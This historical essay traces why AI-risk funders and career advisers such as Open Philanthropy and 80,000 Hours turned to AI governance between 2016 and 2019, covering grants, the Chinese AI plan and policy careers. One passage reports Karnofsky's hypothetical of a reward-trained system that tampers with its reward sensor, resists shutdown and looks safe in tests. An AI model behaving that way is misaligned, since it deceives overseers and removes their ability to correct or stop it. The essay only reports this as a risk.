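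Job losses got a stronger response. In December the White House followed up the October report with *Artificial Intelligence, Automation, and the Economy* (2016), which warned that "aggressive policy action will be needed" to help people whom automation left worse off. President Obama told Wired that he had directed his national security team to worry more about near-term dangers, though he saw some prudence in looking for benchmarks that would show general AI was approaching. His administration had little time to act on any of this before it left office in January 2017.

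### China's plan of July 2017

China's cabinet, the State Council, published its *New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan* on 20 July 2017. In DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017), the plan states that AI has become "a new focus of international competition" and that China has to take the initiative to protect its national security. It sets goals for three dates.

| Year | Position in the world | Output of the core AI industry | Rules |
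|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Level with the most advanced countries | Over 150 billion yuan ($22.5 billion) | First ethical norms and regulations in some areas |
| 2025 | Leading in some technologies | Over 400 billion yuan ($60.3 billion) | First system of laws and ethical norms, with means of assessing AI security |
| 2030 | The main centre of AI innovation | Over 1 trillion yuan ($150.8 billion) | More complete laws and norms |

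Ding compared the first target with an estimated market size of 15 billion yuan in 2017, which implies tenfold growth in three years. The plan also warns of unemployment, invasions of privacy and problems for international relations, and calls for AI to stay "safe, reliable, and controllable". People concerned with AI safety could see an opening there, though most of the plan concerns growth and national strength.

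Chinese officials used the plan partly to compete with one another. Companies and local governments were already investing in AI without a central plan, and Tianjin had announced a $5 billion fund a month earlier. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Beijing's AI Strategy* argues that the Ministry of Science and Technology was using the plan to try to regain authority over high technology. The plan gave the ministry an office to oversee the work, but by the time it opened, 15 government bodies were involved and the industry ministry had issued its own action plan.

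American readers tended to see the Chinese plan as a challenge, as in Axios' *China declares AI war with U.S* (2017). Influence may also have run from the United States to China, since some analysts saw similarities between the plan and the Obama administration's reports. Ding considered this a reasonable hypothesis but cautioned that Americans may too easily assume that other governments react to events as Americans would.

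### Commissions and strategies in 2018

Other governments followed within a year. In April 2018 the European Commission published its first AI strategy and the British government announced an agreement with the AI industry. Both were mainly about investment, skills and adoption, with some attention to ethics. That August the US Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence to advise on AI and defence, and Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, became its chairman.

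These bodies had places for outsiders, and people connected with AI risk filled a few of them. Jaan Tallinn, who had paid for the Puerto Rico conference, joined the European Commission's expert group on AI in June 2018. Jason Matheny, the founding director of CSET, sat on the American commission. The two appointments gave a very small community a hearing it could not have bought, though they did not give it control.

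### Prepared ideas and scarce experts

In the political explanation, ministers decide that their country needs a position on AI, but their own staff know little about it. Most people who do know about AI work for companies or universities and have never written policy. Anyone who understands both AI and policy and has a proposal ready can therefore influence the result with little effort, especially before interest groups have settled on what they want. The law firm Morgan Lewis noted in *Smart Regulations* (2016) that the October 2016 report stressed the need for the government to involve technical experts.

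Ding's own work is a good example. Much of the American debate about China's plans was among people who could not read Chinese. Ding translated Chinese texts on AI policy and compared the two countries' capabilities, and by July 2019 Fortune was interviewing him as GovAI's leader on China (Vanian 2019, *What People Get Wrong About China and Artificial Intelligence*). Ideas also moved between the two countries. In 2017 the research institute of Tencent, one of China's largest technology companies, published a book that discusses the Asilomar principles in detail and calls for "strong regulations" on AI.

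But being heard by the government did not guarantee influence over its decisions. In 2016 the White House listened to MIRI and Bostrom's institute, then concluded that their main worry should hardly affect policy. MIRI's history also weakens the case that an opportunity to advise the government was enough to change an organisation's strategy. MIRI took that opportunity and was pleased with the response, yet it did not move into policy until 2024.

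### Karnofsky's fear of premature regulation

In May 2016, Karnofsky did give a political reason for funding policy analysis, but it was defensive. He thought AI risk had received so much publicity, some of it exaggerated, that premature regulation was "already a live risk". He believed that people trying to raise the profile of AI risk had already contributed to inaccurate reporting, which could encourage bad regulation. They might also turn AI researchers who opposed regulation against any discussion of the risks, which would have undone much of what the Puerto Rico conference achieved.

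This concern counts against the political explanation, because a strategist who shared it would treat growing government interest as a reason for caution and might prefer to say little in public. The concern could still lead to governance work, since someone had to be able to tell officials when not to act. Karnofsky wanted institutions with strong policy expertise to work through different scenarios for transformative AI, and suggested they start with nearer-term problems such as surveillance and drones.

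Judging by the responses to the White House, it was reasonable to fear hostility from researchers. The AAAI wrote that most AI researchers were sceptical of superintelligence as Bostrom presents it, and that false perceptions of threat should not lead anyone to curtail research. The Niskanen Center, a think tank, advised officials to avoid alarming language, and even quoted the Future of Life Institute's view that supporting safety research is better than holding technology back. However, the AAAI also wanted money for safety engineering and suggested that the government consider limits on how fast and how widely machines make decisions in some settings.

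Premature regulation looked less likely, at least in the United States. Morgan Lewis reported that most respondents thought existing rules would be enough with small changes. Robohub's *White House releases reports focusing on opportunities and challenges of AI* (2016) found no push for broad regulation.

### What came before AlphaGo

The main difficulty for the political explanation is that several moves towards governance came before AlphaGo played Lee Sedol. Bostrom had recommended strategic analysis in 2014. The Future of Life Institute offered money for a policy centre in January 2015 and awarded it that July. A 2015 Open Philanthropy overview listed research on law, ethics, economics and policy among the things a donor could fund.

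Political events could more plausibly have influenced Open Philanthropy's decision to make AI risk a priority, because Karnofsky announced it seven weeks after the match and in the same month that the White House announced its workshops. But he wrote that his staff had already spent a couple of months talking to researchers and investigating grants, so they must have begun at about the time of the match, too early for much of a political response to have reached them. The political reason he gave concerned publicity about AI risk, not new plans by governments.

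Dewey gave yet another reason in 2017. He began a talk with strategic risks because effective altruism, the movement to do as much good as possible with limited money and time, had historically given them less attention. This gap in his own community's work would have existed regardless of what governments did.

Politics explains the growth after 2017 much better. Without the State Council's plan, GovAI would have had less reason to publish a long study of China's AI strategy in March 2018, and fewer people would have wanted to read it. Official interest also helps explain why new posts appeared in Washington, far from the AI companies in California and London. It explains Dafoe's research agenda less easily, because he drafted it in the month the Chinese plan came out, although he had another year to revise it.

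Compute may explain some of this growth indirectly. AlphaGo used a lot of hardware, and if that hardware produced the victory, it also produced the political reaction. But that does not make compute anybody's reason for acting. Park reacted to the defeat of a Korean champion, and would presumably have done the same if the program had run on a laptop.

### Rival states as builders

In the argument that compute-heavy AI led to governance, the role of governments is to regulate a few companies. After 2017 it was harder to think of governments only as regulators. A state that expects its security to depend on AI has a reason to help its companies go faster, and no higher authority can make both the United States and China slow down. Strategists who had planned to persuade laboratories now also had to think about treaties, military planning and trust between rivals.

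Ding still described private technology firms as the leading source of Chinese innovation in AI, and thought economic benefit was the government's main motive. The plan set targets for industrial output and international rank, but not for building AGI. However, the state was gaining influence over the firms through public investment funds, Communist Party committees and special shares. An agreement among laboratories would achieve little if one of their governments could overrule it.

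Ding also thought Americans overestimated the competition from China. He built an index of each country's share of the world's AI capabilities, using measures of hardware, data, research and commercial activity. China scored 17 out of 100 and the United States 33. China led only in data, and the two countries would draw level only if data counted more than four times as much as each of the other factors. He called the index a first attempt, and it depends heavily on which measures were available, but only a large error would reverse the order.

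Fear of a rival can cause a real race even if the rival's strength is exaggerated. In the Fortune interview, Vanian reports Ding's worry that misinformation about China could push the United States into excessive or misguided policy. The political opening was therefore risky for the people who used it. Washington was most willing to listen to advice about AI when it feared losing to China, and in the 2013 race model, teams take the fewest precautions when they are hostile and closely matched.

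State rivalry also affected hardware. The Chinese plan lists high-end chips among the country's weaknesses. In October 2017 the science ministry announced a project to develop, by 2021, a neural-network chip with 20 times the performance and energy efficiency of Nvidia's M40. If such projects succeeded, fewer of the world's AI chips would come from companies that Western governments could regulate.

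## What reasons the largest funder gave, and what it paid for

Open Philanthropy was the largest funder of AI-risk work in these years, and it published its reasons for two separate decisions, mostly when it made them. In 2014 and 2015 Karnofsky, who ran the organisation, came to think that AI risk was a serious problem. He and his colleagues then had to decide how much to spend on policy and institutions, and how much on computer science. His reasons for taking up the problem do not necessarily explain why they funded governance.

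### Why Karnofsky took up AI risk

In a 2016 account of how his views had changed, published by Open Philanthropy, Karnofsky recalled feeling unqualified to judge MIRI's arguments when he first heard them in 2007. It mattered most to him that nobody with relevant expertise endorsed them. He supposed that computer scientists had strong objections but hadn't bothered to write them down. By 2012 he thought he knew the main objection. MIRI seemed to assume that advanced AI would be an "agent", which pursues goals on its own, whereas he expected "tools", which analyse a question and leave the decision to a person.

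He began to doubt this after moving to San Francisco in 2013 and meeting more people who worked in AI. He got the impression that their colleagues had no particular argument against the risk, but were uninterested in it or afraid of looking unserious. Open Philanthropy started a first investigation in January 2014, and by June he guessed that researchers were neglecting a problem that deserved work.

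*Superintelligence* came out the next month. Karnofsky described the book and the reaction to it as his "most dramatic update". He had expected AI researchers to ignore it or pan it. Instead, public figures praised it, and Stuart Russell, a leading AI professor, agreed that getting an AI's values to match people's was a real problem. The critics Karnofsky read did not convince him, and none of them used his distinction between tools and agents. He called the Puerto Rico conference "another major update". He stopped believing in the hidden objections, though he did not take the open letter as an endorsement of Bostrom.

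Karnofsky's account lets us separate the effect of Bostrom's book from the effect of its reception fairly well, which is usually hard to do. He had known the arguments for seven years and thought Bostrom had mostly stated them more clearly. In 2014 and 2015 he learned how experts responded to them. This supports the recognition explanation more than the idea that Bostrom's arguments were persuasive in themselves, although the experts would have had less to respond to without the book.

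Deep learning influenced Karnofsky less. He had learned more about it and about reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards. Reinforcement learning seemed to make agents easier to build than tools, and both methods made it very hard to see how a system reached its decisions, so AI looked more dangerous to him. He did not discuss what deep learning cost, who could afford it or how many laboratories were ahead.

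He had never believed in the plan for a small safety group to build AI first, so rising costs could not have made him give up on it either. His other reasons included a better opinion of the effective altruism community and improvements in how MIRI was run. He also thought his changing social circle had played a minor part.

### The case of May 2016

By early 2015 Karnofsky believed the risk was real, but he was unsure whether work on it needed his money. The book, the open letter and Musk's gift had drawn so much attention that other donors might now fund it. He changed his mind over the following year because of a survey of the field that Dewey did on contract for Open Philanthropy, and because he came to expect transformative AI sooner than he had before.

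In May 2016 Karnofsky put the chance of transformative AI within 20 years at 10% or more. He considered that figure moderately robust, and was highly confident that even the most thorough investigation would give at least 1%. He worried about two kinds of catastrophe:

- **Misuse.** AI might greatly speed up the development of some powerful technology, which authoritarian rulers or terrorists could then use.
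- **Accidents.** A capable system might pursue its assigned goal in ways its makers did not intend. Karnofsky gave the example of a system trained by rewards that learns to tamper with its own reward sensor and to avoid being shut down. It might appear safe in tests because it had not yet become capable enough to try this.

Karnofsky gave job losses lower priority because he expected them to develop gradually and to attract other people's attention. He mentioned competition in only one sentence, about how institutions racing to deploy AI might neglect precautions. This is Bostrom's concern, but Karnofsky did not base his case on it.

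He was interested in policy mainly because of the danger of misuse, and he thought too few institutions were studying how to prevent it. But he was less sure of policy work than of technical research. He could list specific technical problems for researchers to work on, but felt only "preliminarily" that there was useful policy work to do. He also thought technical research might help policy by showing that accidents were easy to prevent, which would let people concentrate on misuse.

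He again checked his judgement against researchers' opinions. His staff asked to talk to 35 AI researchers, deliberately including likely critics, and had spoken to 25 by the time he wrote. They met fewer strong sceptics than they expected, though a few prominent researchers who might have been sceptical declined to talk.

At the end of the post, Karnofsky listed his reservations about the whole plan. One was that several well-funded AI laboratories had said they wanted to reduce the risks and might end up doing all the useful work themselves. He treated this as a possible reason for a donor to stay out. Someone who believed that AI's need for compute was a reason to work on governance would have seen these laboratories as the obvious organizations to try to influence or regulate.

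### A field without a home

Dewey gave more weight to competition in his 2017 talk. He expected that people would come to exert most of their influence on the world through AI. He thought countries or companies that foresaw this might race one another or start a conflict early, and a winner might use its advantage for its own benefit. Like Bostrom, he thought racing would also make accidents more likely. Dewey had worked at Bostrom's institute and named *Superintelligence* among the work to build on, so the book's strategic arguments did reach the funder through him.

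Yet Open Philanthropy did not know how to turn this concern into grants. "We're not really sure how to build this field," Dewey said. Technical research fit into university computer science, where professors could take on students at once, and Open Philanthropy had already made large grants to Russell's centre at Berkeley and Yoshua Bengio's institute in Montreal. A strategist would need to know about geopolitics, global governance, the history of technology and machine learning, and no academic field taught all of that. Open Philanthropy was therefore making a few experimental grants to see who would do good work. This difficulty, which Farquhar had also suspected, explains the low spending on governance in 2017 better than a lack of interest.

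When an audience member asked how building a field would prevent an arms race, Dewey replied that nobody should be making up a strategy in a panic at the last minute. He wanted people working full-time on plans that would let rival groups coordinate.

When another questioner asked about slowing AI down, Dewey doubted that his community had good ways to do it, because there was so much money and pressure behind AI. According to the compute explanation, AI's need for capital makes it easier to govern, but Dewey thought the capital already behind AI made at least one kind of governance, slowing it down, harder.

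### The grants

In *Our AI governance grantmaking so far* (2020), Luke Muehlhauser, who had investigated the CSET grant, listed 37 grants that Open Philanthropy had made at least partly for their effect on AI governance. For each grant, he guessed whether less than 35%, between 35% and 90%, or more than 90% of the money had supported governance.

| Year | Grants on the list | Over 90% for governance |
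|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 1 | 0 |
| 2016 | 4 | 1 |
| 2017 | 6 | 3 |
| 2018 | 7 | 3 |
| 2019 | 2 | 1 |
| 2020 | 17 | 14 |

Of the 22 grants in the last column, 14 date from 2020, after strategists had turned to governance. The counts are only a rough guide to what Open Philanthropy wanted, because its spending also depended on staff time and the opportunities available.

The first grant in that column went to Yudkowsky's old opponent in debate, Robin Hanson, at George Mason University. The three from 2017 show how varied the experiments were:

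- Two law professors at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) planned to hire two fellows for three years to do research and hold meetings, according to Open Philanthropy's *UCLA School of Law — AI Governance*.
- Dafoe received two gifts to study the global politics of AI, which Good Ventures' *Yale University — Research on the Global Politics of AI* dates to July 2017. They paid for two research assistants and helped him move to Oxford for a year.
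- Richard Danzig, a former Secretary of the US Navy, was to finish a manuscript on the risks of advanced technology and give about four speeches to military and intelligence officials. His grant went through a Washington think tank, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS). In Open Philanthropy's *Center for a New American Security — Technological Risks and National Security*, the stated reason is that the funder shared many of his concerns about accidents and thought national security officials would listen to him.

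The 2018 grants include a renewal for Danzig and further money for Dafoe at Oxford. Open Philanthropy's *Center for a New American Security — Outreach on Technological Risk* describes the Danzig renewal. The table lists both amounts with the other main grants.

| Date | Recipient | Amount | Share for governance | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | Future of Life Institute | $1,186,000 | Under 35% | More grants from its call for proposals |
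| March 2017 | OpenAI | $30,000,000 | 35% to 90% | A part in its decisions on safety and governance |
| May 2017 | UCLA School of Law | $1,536,222 | Over 90% | Research and meetings on AI policy |
| July 2017 | Yale (Dafoe) | $299,320 | Over 90% | Research on the global politics of AI |
| August 2017 | CNAS (Danzig) | $260,000 | Over 90% | Advice to national security officials |
| 2018 | Oxford (Dafoe) | $429,770 | Over 90% | Continuation of the Yale research |
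| September 2018 | CNAS (Danzig) | $400,352 | Over 90% | Outreach to officials in the US and abroad |
| January 2019 | Georgetown (CSET) | $55,000,000 | Over 90% | Analysis and advice for policymakers |

The five grants to UCLA, Dafoe and Danzig total $2.9 million. CSET's $55 million grant was nearly 19 times as much. Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2017)* records a single award to MIRI in October 2017 of $3.75 million over three years, which was also more than the five grants combined.

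Muehlhauser also put Hanson's grant and a 2018 grant to the Wilson Center, another Washington think tank, in the class of grants with over 90% going to governance. If each had been as large as UCLA's, CSET would still account for about 90% of the money. The Future of Humanity Institute also received general grants in 2017 and 2018, but he guessed that less than 35% of that money went to governance.

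Most of the money in Open Philanthropy's turn to governance came from one decision in January 2019, but its choice of whom to support had begun to shift in 2016 or 2017. These dates matter for the compute explanation because OpenAI published its figures on training compute between them, in May 2018.

### A seat on OpenAI's board

Some of the OpenAI grant was also for governance. Muehlhauser guessed that this part was between $10.5 million and $27 million. Even the lower figure is more than three times the total of the five small grants. Including this part of the OpenAI grant lowers CSET's share of the governance money to between 65% and 80%.

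Open Philanthropy also came closest to the few-firms picture in its reasons for this grant. It wanted to work closely with one of the "small number of existing organizations" in industry that were trying to build transformative AI, were advancing the state of the art and employed top researchers. *OpenAI general support* (2017) names OpenAI and DeepMind as the two best examples. Open Philanthropy argued that if transformative AI arrived within 20 years, OpenAI would probably have far more influence on events than any group that only studied the risks. It added that such companies could also make safety research more respectable and help shape policy discussions.

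Open Philanthropy could use its money and board seat to influence OpenAI, one of the few organizations building advanced AI. Karnofsky joined the board and planned to visit about once a week and to press for safety research and analysis of future policy problems. OpenAI had originally asked only about funding for safety research, but Open Philanthropy proposed the larger partnership.

However, Open Philanthropy singled out these few organisations for their aims, results and staff, and did not mention computers or costs. It thought Vicarious might also qualify, although Karnofsky had reported in 2016 that the start-up had raised only $72 million. The grant came three months before Sutskever told Musk that large clusters had become decisive. So the belief that there were few important AI developers influenced a major grant before the first record of anyone involved attributing their small number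 to hardware.

Personal ties may also have influenced the choice. Open Philanthropy disclosed that two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, were its technical advisers and shared a house with Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister. Critics at the time questioned the size of the grant. Hoffman (2017) wrote in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive* that it was larger than all of Open Philanthropy's other AI safety grants combined, and suspected that its real function was to align the two organisations socially. Open Philanthropy admitted that it could not easily communicate its full thinking on the grant's size, so it may have had reasons it did not publish.

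### Founding CSET

Open Philanthropy funded CSET because it expected demands for government action to grow if AI kept progressing quickly. It thought decisions on funding or regulation could do a great deal of good or harm, depending on details that were hard to foresee, so it wanted officials to have good advice. Open Philanthropy's *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology* takes one of its main arguments from Danzig's report, *Technology Roulette*, which the 2017 grant had allowed him to produce. Danzig thought national security officials were too preoccupied with technological superiority, which does not prevent accidents or arms races. Open Philanthropy agreed, and believed pursuing superiority single-mindedly could make those dangers much worse.

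The 2017 experiments contributed staff as well as arguments to later work. Helen Toner had investigated the UCLA grant and Danzig's first grant on behalf of Open Philanthropy. She then studied Chinese AI in Beijing and joined CSET's founding team, which also included a former CIA analyst of Chinese science and technology.

The timing of the grant depended a good deal on Jason Matheny. He had run the US intelligence agencies' research organisation, cared about risks from new technology, and had the respect of the officials Open Philanthropy consulted. Open Philanthropy considered this combination unique, called the grant the best chance it could expect for some time, and said it would reconsider its support if he left. Two more grants in 2021 brought the total for CSET to about $102 million.

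This decision fits the political explanation better than any other in the record. But Open Philanthropy was responding to a demand for advice, which it expected to grow, and it also wanted to correct some of officials' existing beliefs. It still worried that regulation would come too early, and one of the main risks it listed for the grant was that CSET might attract regulators' attention prematurely.

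In explaining its largest grant for governance, Open Philanthropy mentioned computing once, in a list of subjects on which CSET would advise. It did not argue that AI's dependence on hardware gave governments something to control, though it could have cited OpenAI's figures, which had been public for eight months.

Muehlhauser later gave an example of the kind of success he hoped for. In 1991 two American foundations, Carnegie and MacArthur, funded a task force on what might happen to the Soviet Union's nuclear weapons. The task force briefed Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar, who introduced a programme that had dismantled or eliminated more than 7,600 warheads by 2013. Muehlhauser used the example to show how much a foundation can achieve by paying for expert advice, not to suggest that AI resembles loose nuclear weapons or that arms control was urgent. The example also shows why a funder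 might begin in Washington without a particular view on which companies will build AI.

### Why the funder preferred research to advocacy

Muehlhauser used the term "sign uncertainty" for cases where nobody knows whether achieving a goal would do good or harm. For example, stricter regulation in the United States and Europe might reduce catastrophic risks, or shift AI development to countries with lower safety standards. Faster progress might make politics more cooperative by making everyone richer, or leave too little time to prepare.

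He gave a numerical example with two grants of $1 million each:

- The first has a 60% chance of achieving nothing and a 40% chance of producing 100 units of benefit. Its expected value is 0.4 × 100 = 40 units, or $25,000 per unit.
- The second has the same 40% chance of producing 100 units of benefit, but also a 20% chance of doing 100 units of harm. Its expected value is 40 − 20 = 20 units, or $50,000 per unit.

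The second grant is twice as likely to help as to harm, but it is worth only half as much as the first. A funder that accepts many failures can more easily tolerate grants that achieve nothing than grants that backfire. Muehlhauser had encountered this problem more often in governance than in technical research.

The example also shows why research was attractive. If a study could identify the harmful cases in advance, the funder could avoid them. The second grant would then be worth 40 units again, so the study would be worth 20 units, as much as the original grant. Training capable people has a similar advantage, because they can choose their goals later, when they know more. Advocacy for a particular law commits the funder before the uncertainty is resolved. Muehlhauser did support advocacy for a few goals he thought sound, such as making officials aware of how hard it is to be confident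 that an advanced system is safe. But in 2020 Open Philanthropy still had no definite list of such goals.

Building institutions only partly avoids the problem. CSET's funder recognised that the centre could prompt bad regulation. Giving $30 million to a leading AI laboratory might speed up progress, and Muehlhauser lists faster progress as an example of an uncertain goal.

The compute explanation also leaves sign uncertainty unresolved. Visible firms and scarce chips may make regulation more likely to take effect, but they do not show which regulation would be beneficial. Suppose that concentration in a few firms raised the chance that Muehlhauser's second grant would help from 40% to 60%, and the chance that it would harm from 20% to 30%. Its value would increase from 20 units to 30. If harm were the more likely result, the same proportional change would make the grant worse. A funder facing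 this uncertainty would first want to know which policies help, and could reasonably pay for research on that even if AI developers were numerous and hard to find.

### How much room this leaves for compute

Open Philanthropy's record suggests that its reasons differed from decision to decision. Researchers' recognition of the risk did the most to persuade Karnofsky that it was worth working on. Policy interested him because he was concerned about misuse and because few institutions were studying it. Dewey added Bostrom's worry about races to develop AI. Political demand was central to the case for CSET. None of these reasons depends on AI being expensive.

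It is unlikely, at least in 2016, that compute went unmentioned because it was too obvious. Karnofsky discussed hardware that May as evidence about when transformative AI might arrive. He thought affordable computers might already match the processing power of a human brain, but that this had little bearing on what AI could do. He noted that AlphaGo's victories might be less surprising given the investment and hardware behind them, and that better hardware had been a key factor in making deep learning effective. But if the path to transformative AI was short, he expected it to involve perhaps one to three more breakthroughs as general as deep learning. He had considered computing power and thought ideas mattered more, much as Sutskever had three months earlier.

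The case is less clear for 2019. Karnofsky's views on AI progress relied heavily on private conversations, many of them with Amodei, who later co-wrote OpenAI's analysis of the compute trend. Karnofsky also joined OpenAI's board in 2017, when the laboratory was learning how much hardware it would need. By January 2019 he may well have believed that only a few rich organisations could build the most advanced AI, and that belief may have made a large grant for advice to governments seem more urgent. If so, compute affected how much Open Philanthropy spent on governance, some years after it had decided that governance was worth funding.

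## What people were told when they moved into AI policy careers

Open Philanthropy could pay for policy jobs, but it also needed people who wanted to do them. Many people who worried about AI took career advice from 80,000 Hours, an effective altruism charity. In 2016 it steered them towards technical research, but by 2019 it wanted hundreds of them to specialise in American AI policy. The charity explained its advice at length, so its guides are a good record of the reasons people heard.

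### Technical research first

80,000 Hours published its first profile of AI risk in April 2016, a month after AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol. *How and why to use your career to make artificial intelligence safer* (2016), which announced the profile, put funding for the problem at well under $10 million a year. It described the main opportunity as research in philosophy, computer science and mathematics to keep an AI's goals in line with human intentions. It did not mention policy. Open Philanthropy's plans from the following month did include policy analysis, so 80,000 Hours was, if anything, slightly behind the funder on policy.

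By 2017 policy had become the charity's second recommendation. Its research director, Robert Wiblin, still ranked technical research first, ahead of research on how governments should bring intelligent machines into society safely. He estimated that fewer than 100 people were working on making AI safe, and that spending would reach $9 million that year, up from $3 million in 2015. He put the chance of a serious catastrophe within a century at 1 to 10%, and thought that doubling the effort would reduce that risk by about a hundredth. By those estimates, another $10 million or so a year would lower the chance of catastrophe by 0.01 to 0.1 percentage points.

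Wiblin recommended policy research because he thought governments were "sure to take a keen interest" if AI became the most important change of the century. This is close to the political explanation, though he was predicting official interest more than responding to it. He credited recent progress partly to faster processors and huge investments by companies like Google. But he used this to argue that AI's effects might be large and sudden, and drew no conclusion about who could be governed.

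### Brundage's guide of 2017

Miles Brundage wrote the charity's first detailed guide to policy careers. He had criticised Bostrom's strategy chapters two years earlier and was by then a researcher at Bostrom's institute. Wiblin (2017), in *Miles Brundage on the world's desperate need for AI strategists*, introduced readers to the subject that June with questions such as who would decide when a smarter-than-human system was safe to use, and whether preventing an arms race would require a treaty.

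Brundage's *Guide to working in AI policy and strategy* argued that policy was as important as technical safety research and had become more neglected, because the number of technical researchers had grown so much. He estimated that less than 10% of AI policy work dealt with the highly capable systems of the future. Most of it concerned nearer problems such as driverless cars and drones. He thought the work was urgent because solutions might take a long time to implement, because some questions are easier to settle before people's views and interests harden, and because AI might advance suddenly. These arguments would apply equally if AI were cheap to build.

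The guide describes four kinds of work: research, jobs in government or industry, advocacy, and recruitment. Brundage favoured research for the time being, since there were few good proposals to advocate. For people who wanted to put policy into practice, he recommended companies and non-profits such as Google, DeepMind, Microsoft, Facebook and OpenAI, which he expected to go on driving AI progress for at least the near future. This is part of the few-firms picture, but he used it to choose employers and did not attribute the companies' lead to hardware. Computing power comes up among his research questions in a different connection, as something that hackers and their targets might compete over. (80,000 Hours later updated parts of the guide, so some passages may be more recent than 2017.)

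Bostrom's influence is easier to find. Brundage listed *Superintelligence* as essential reading on long-term policy. In an appendix, he asked Nick Beckstead of Open Philanthropy to name the biggest breakthrough in AI policy so far. Beckstead answered that the most important strategic consideration was probably that a fast takeoff might give someone, or something, a decisive strategic advantage. People who used the guide to choose a career in 2017 would therefore have found Bostrom's argument in it, but not the argument from compute.

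### Bowerman's case for Washington

In early 2019 Niel Bowerman, the specialist on AI policy careers at 80,000 Hours, argued for working on policy in the United States. 80,000 Hours revised his article in July 2023, but it also posted a summary of the original. According to the summary, Bowerman thought the US government was likely to be a key actor in how people develop and use advanced AI. He saw a race in which developers neglect safety as one of the main dangers, and thought governments could either encourage or prevent it. He also claimed there was room for hundreds of people to build expertise.

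The revised version, 80,000 Hours' *Working in US AI policy* (2019), gives the calculation behind that number. At least 20 senior officials ought to be familiar with advanced AI, and a typical entrant has about a 10% chance of reaching a senior post, so it is worthwhile for 20 ÷ 0.1 = 200 people to try. It also roughly estimates the influence they might gain by dividing the government's $1.7 trillion discretionary budget among about 4,000 political appointees, which gives $425 million each. 80,000 Hours warned that this method counts the same money several times and that the result is closer to an upper bound. It expected most people who took this path to have little effect, but recommended it because a few might have a very large one.

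The argument from compute does appear in the revised article, in response to the objection that countries have a poor record of solving problems together, as with climate change. 80,000 Hours replied that agreement on AI might be easier if only a few actors could build it. A footnote added that training costs were rising as systems needed more compute, so perhaps only the best-resourced governments and companies could afford the largest models.

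The footnote clearly states the idea that expensive hardware makes AI easier to govern. But it answers a doubt about whether policy could succeed and is not one of the four main reasons for choosing policy: the government's power, the influence individuals can have there, its shortage of AI skills, and the value of government careers in general. Because of the 2023 revision, the footnote is also unreliable evidence of what readers learned in 2019.

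Better evidence for 2019 comes from Giving Compass, a website for donors that reproduced a passage from the original. In that passage, Bowerman wrote that private organisations did most of the leading research, and named DeepMind and OpenAI. A reader of the summary who asked about working in the European Union was told that such work would be valuable, but that few if any of the very top AI companies were there apart from DeepMind, which would soon be outside the EU because of Brexit. The location of a few companies had therefore become a reason for choosing one government over another, while the cost of computers was not part of the answer.

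By 2023 the advice covered hardware. The revised article's list of agencies that might matter includes the Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers American export controls, and the office responsible for the CHIPS Act, which supports chip-making. The article also lists chip design and manufacture among the useful kinds of expertise. This advice is what the compute explanation would predict, but it came several years after the turn to governance.

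### Ways in

People who wanted to study long-term AI policy in 2017 had very few places to do it. Brundage's "nearly comprehensive" list had eight entries, three of which were AI laboratories. No established doctoral programme existed. Beckstead thought Dafoe was the best option as a supervisor and, failing that, suggested that people spend 50 to 500 hours on a question by themselves to see whether they could make progress.

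The group Dafoe was helping to build at Oxford therefore trained newcomers as well as doing research. In his 2017 talk, Dafoe told potential recruits that it needed "virtually every skill set", from mathematical modelling to media strategy, and referred them to a career guide. He repeated a remark from the Asilomar conference that AI strategy was where AI safety had been two years before, when only a handful of people worked on it full-time. In his guide, Brundage writes that the programme has "several researchers" and gives no other headcount.

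In Washington, people could start at a think tank, in Congress or on a fellowship. Fellowships provide money, training and contacts, and some come with a job in government. Brundage recommended general fellowships, such as those the American Association for the Advancement of Science runs for people with recent doctorates. By 2023, 80,000 Hours was also recommending newer ones, including the Horizon Fellowship and TechCongress. It preferred jobs in Congress to entry-level jobs in federal agencies, where promotion is slow, and it advised many people to get a law degree or a master's first.

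But it recommended a policy job at a leading laboratory over one of similar seniority in Washington, because laboratories would have more influence on AI in the short term, each had fewer senior staff, and people could move from them into government later. Brundage (2024), in *FAQs and General Advice on AI Policy Careers*, pointed out that staff in industry and government, though close to the technology and to decisions, have less freedom to publish, while universities and civil society groups have more independence but less money.

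### Four people who moved

Brundage himself took the laboratory route, going from a doctoral programme on science, technology and society at Arizona State University to Oxford and then, by February 2019, to OpenAI's policy team. In an 80,000 Hours interview that month, *Askell, Brundage & Clark on whether policy has a hope*, he called the distinction between short-term and long-term policy "super overblown" and admitted he had helped spread it. His estimate that less than 10% of the work was long-term had depended on that distinction. He now thought the two kinds of policy involved many of the same organisations and perhaps the same measures, such as "managing compute, possibly". By then he had been working on policy for years, and OpenAI had learned in 2017 how much hardware it would need.

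His colleagues had also come from outside AI research. 80,000 Hours said that Amanda Askell had a doctorate in philosophy and was studying races between AI developers, and that Jack Clark had reported on neural networks for Bloomberg. Clark spent perhaps half his time explaining AI to policymakers and others. He said that every month some government, billionaire or company made a new statement about AI, and that his team had to revise its plans to account for the newcomer.

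Bowerman studied physics at Oxford and planned to go into climate policy, but the arguments about AI risk changed his mind. He became assistant director of Bostrom's institute, where he helped raise £3 million, and then joined 80,000 Hours. He was already heading for policy and had no plans to build AI, so rising hardware costs can't have put him off building it.

None of these four moves led to a government job, although Bowerman's article describes governments as more neglected than laboratories. Jason Matheny moved from government to CSET.

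### Jobs, money and degrees

A sceptic could say that this advice followed jobs and funding more than any theory of how AI develops, and there is some evidence of this for 2019. Bowerman's article was published in February, a month after the CSET grant, and it thanks Luke Muehlhauser and Helen Toner, who were both involved in founding CSET, for their comments. The revised article also discloses that Open Philanthropy was the charity's largest funder.

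The objection is weaker for 2017, when there were few jobs for the advice to follow. Brundage recommended policy partly because so few people were doing it, and he expected that putting long-term policy into practice would not become especially important for years. A careers adviser also has to consider whether jobs exist. Funding probably does more to explain why the charity could ask for hundreds of people in 2019 than why it recommended policy at all.

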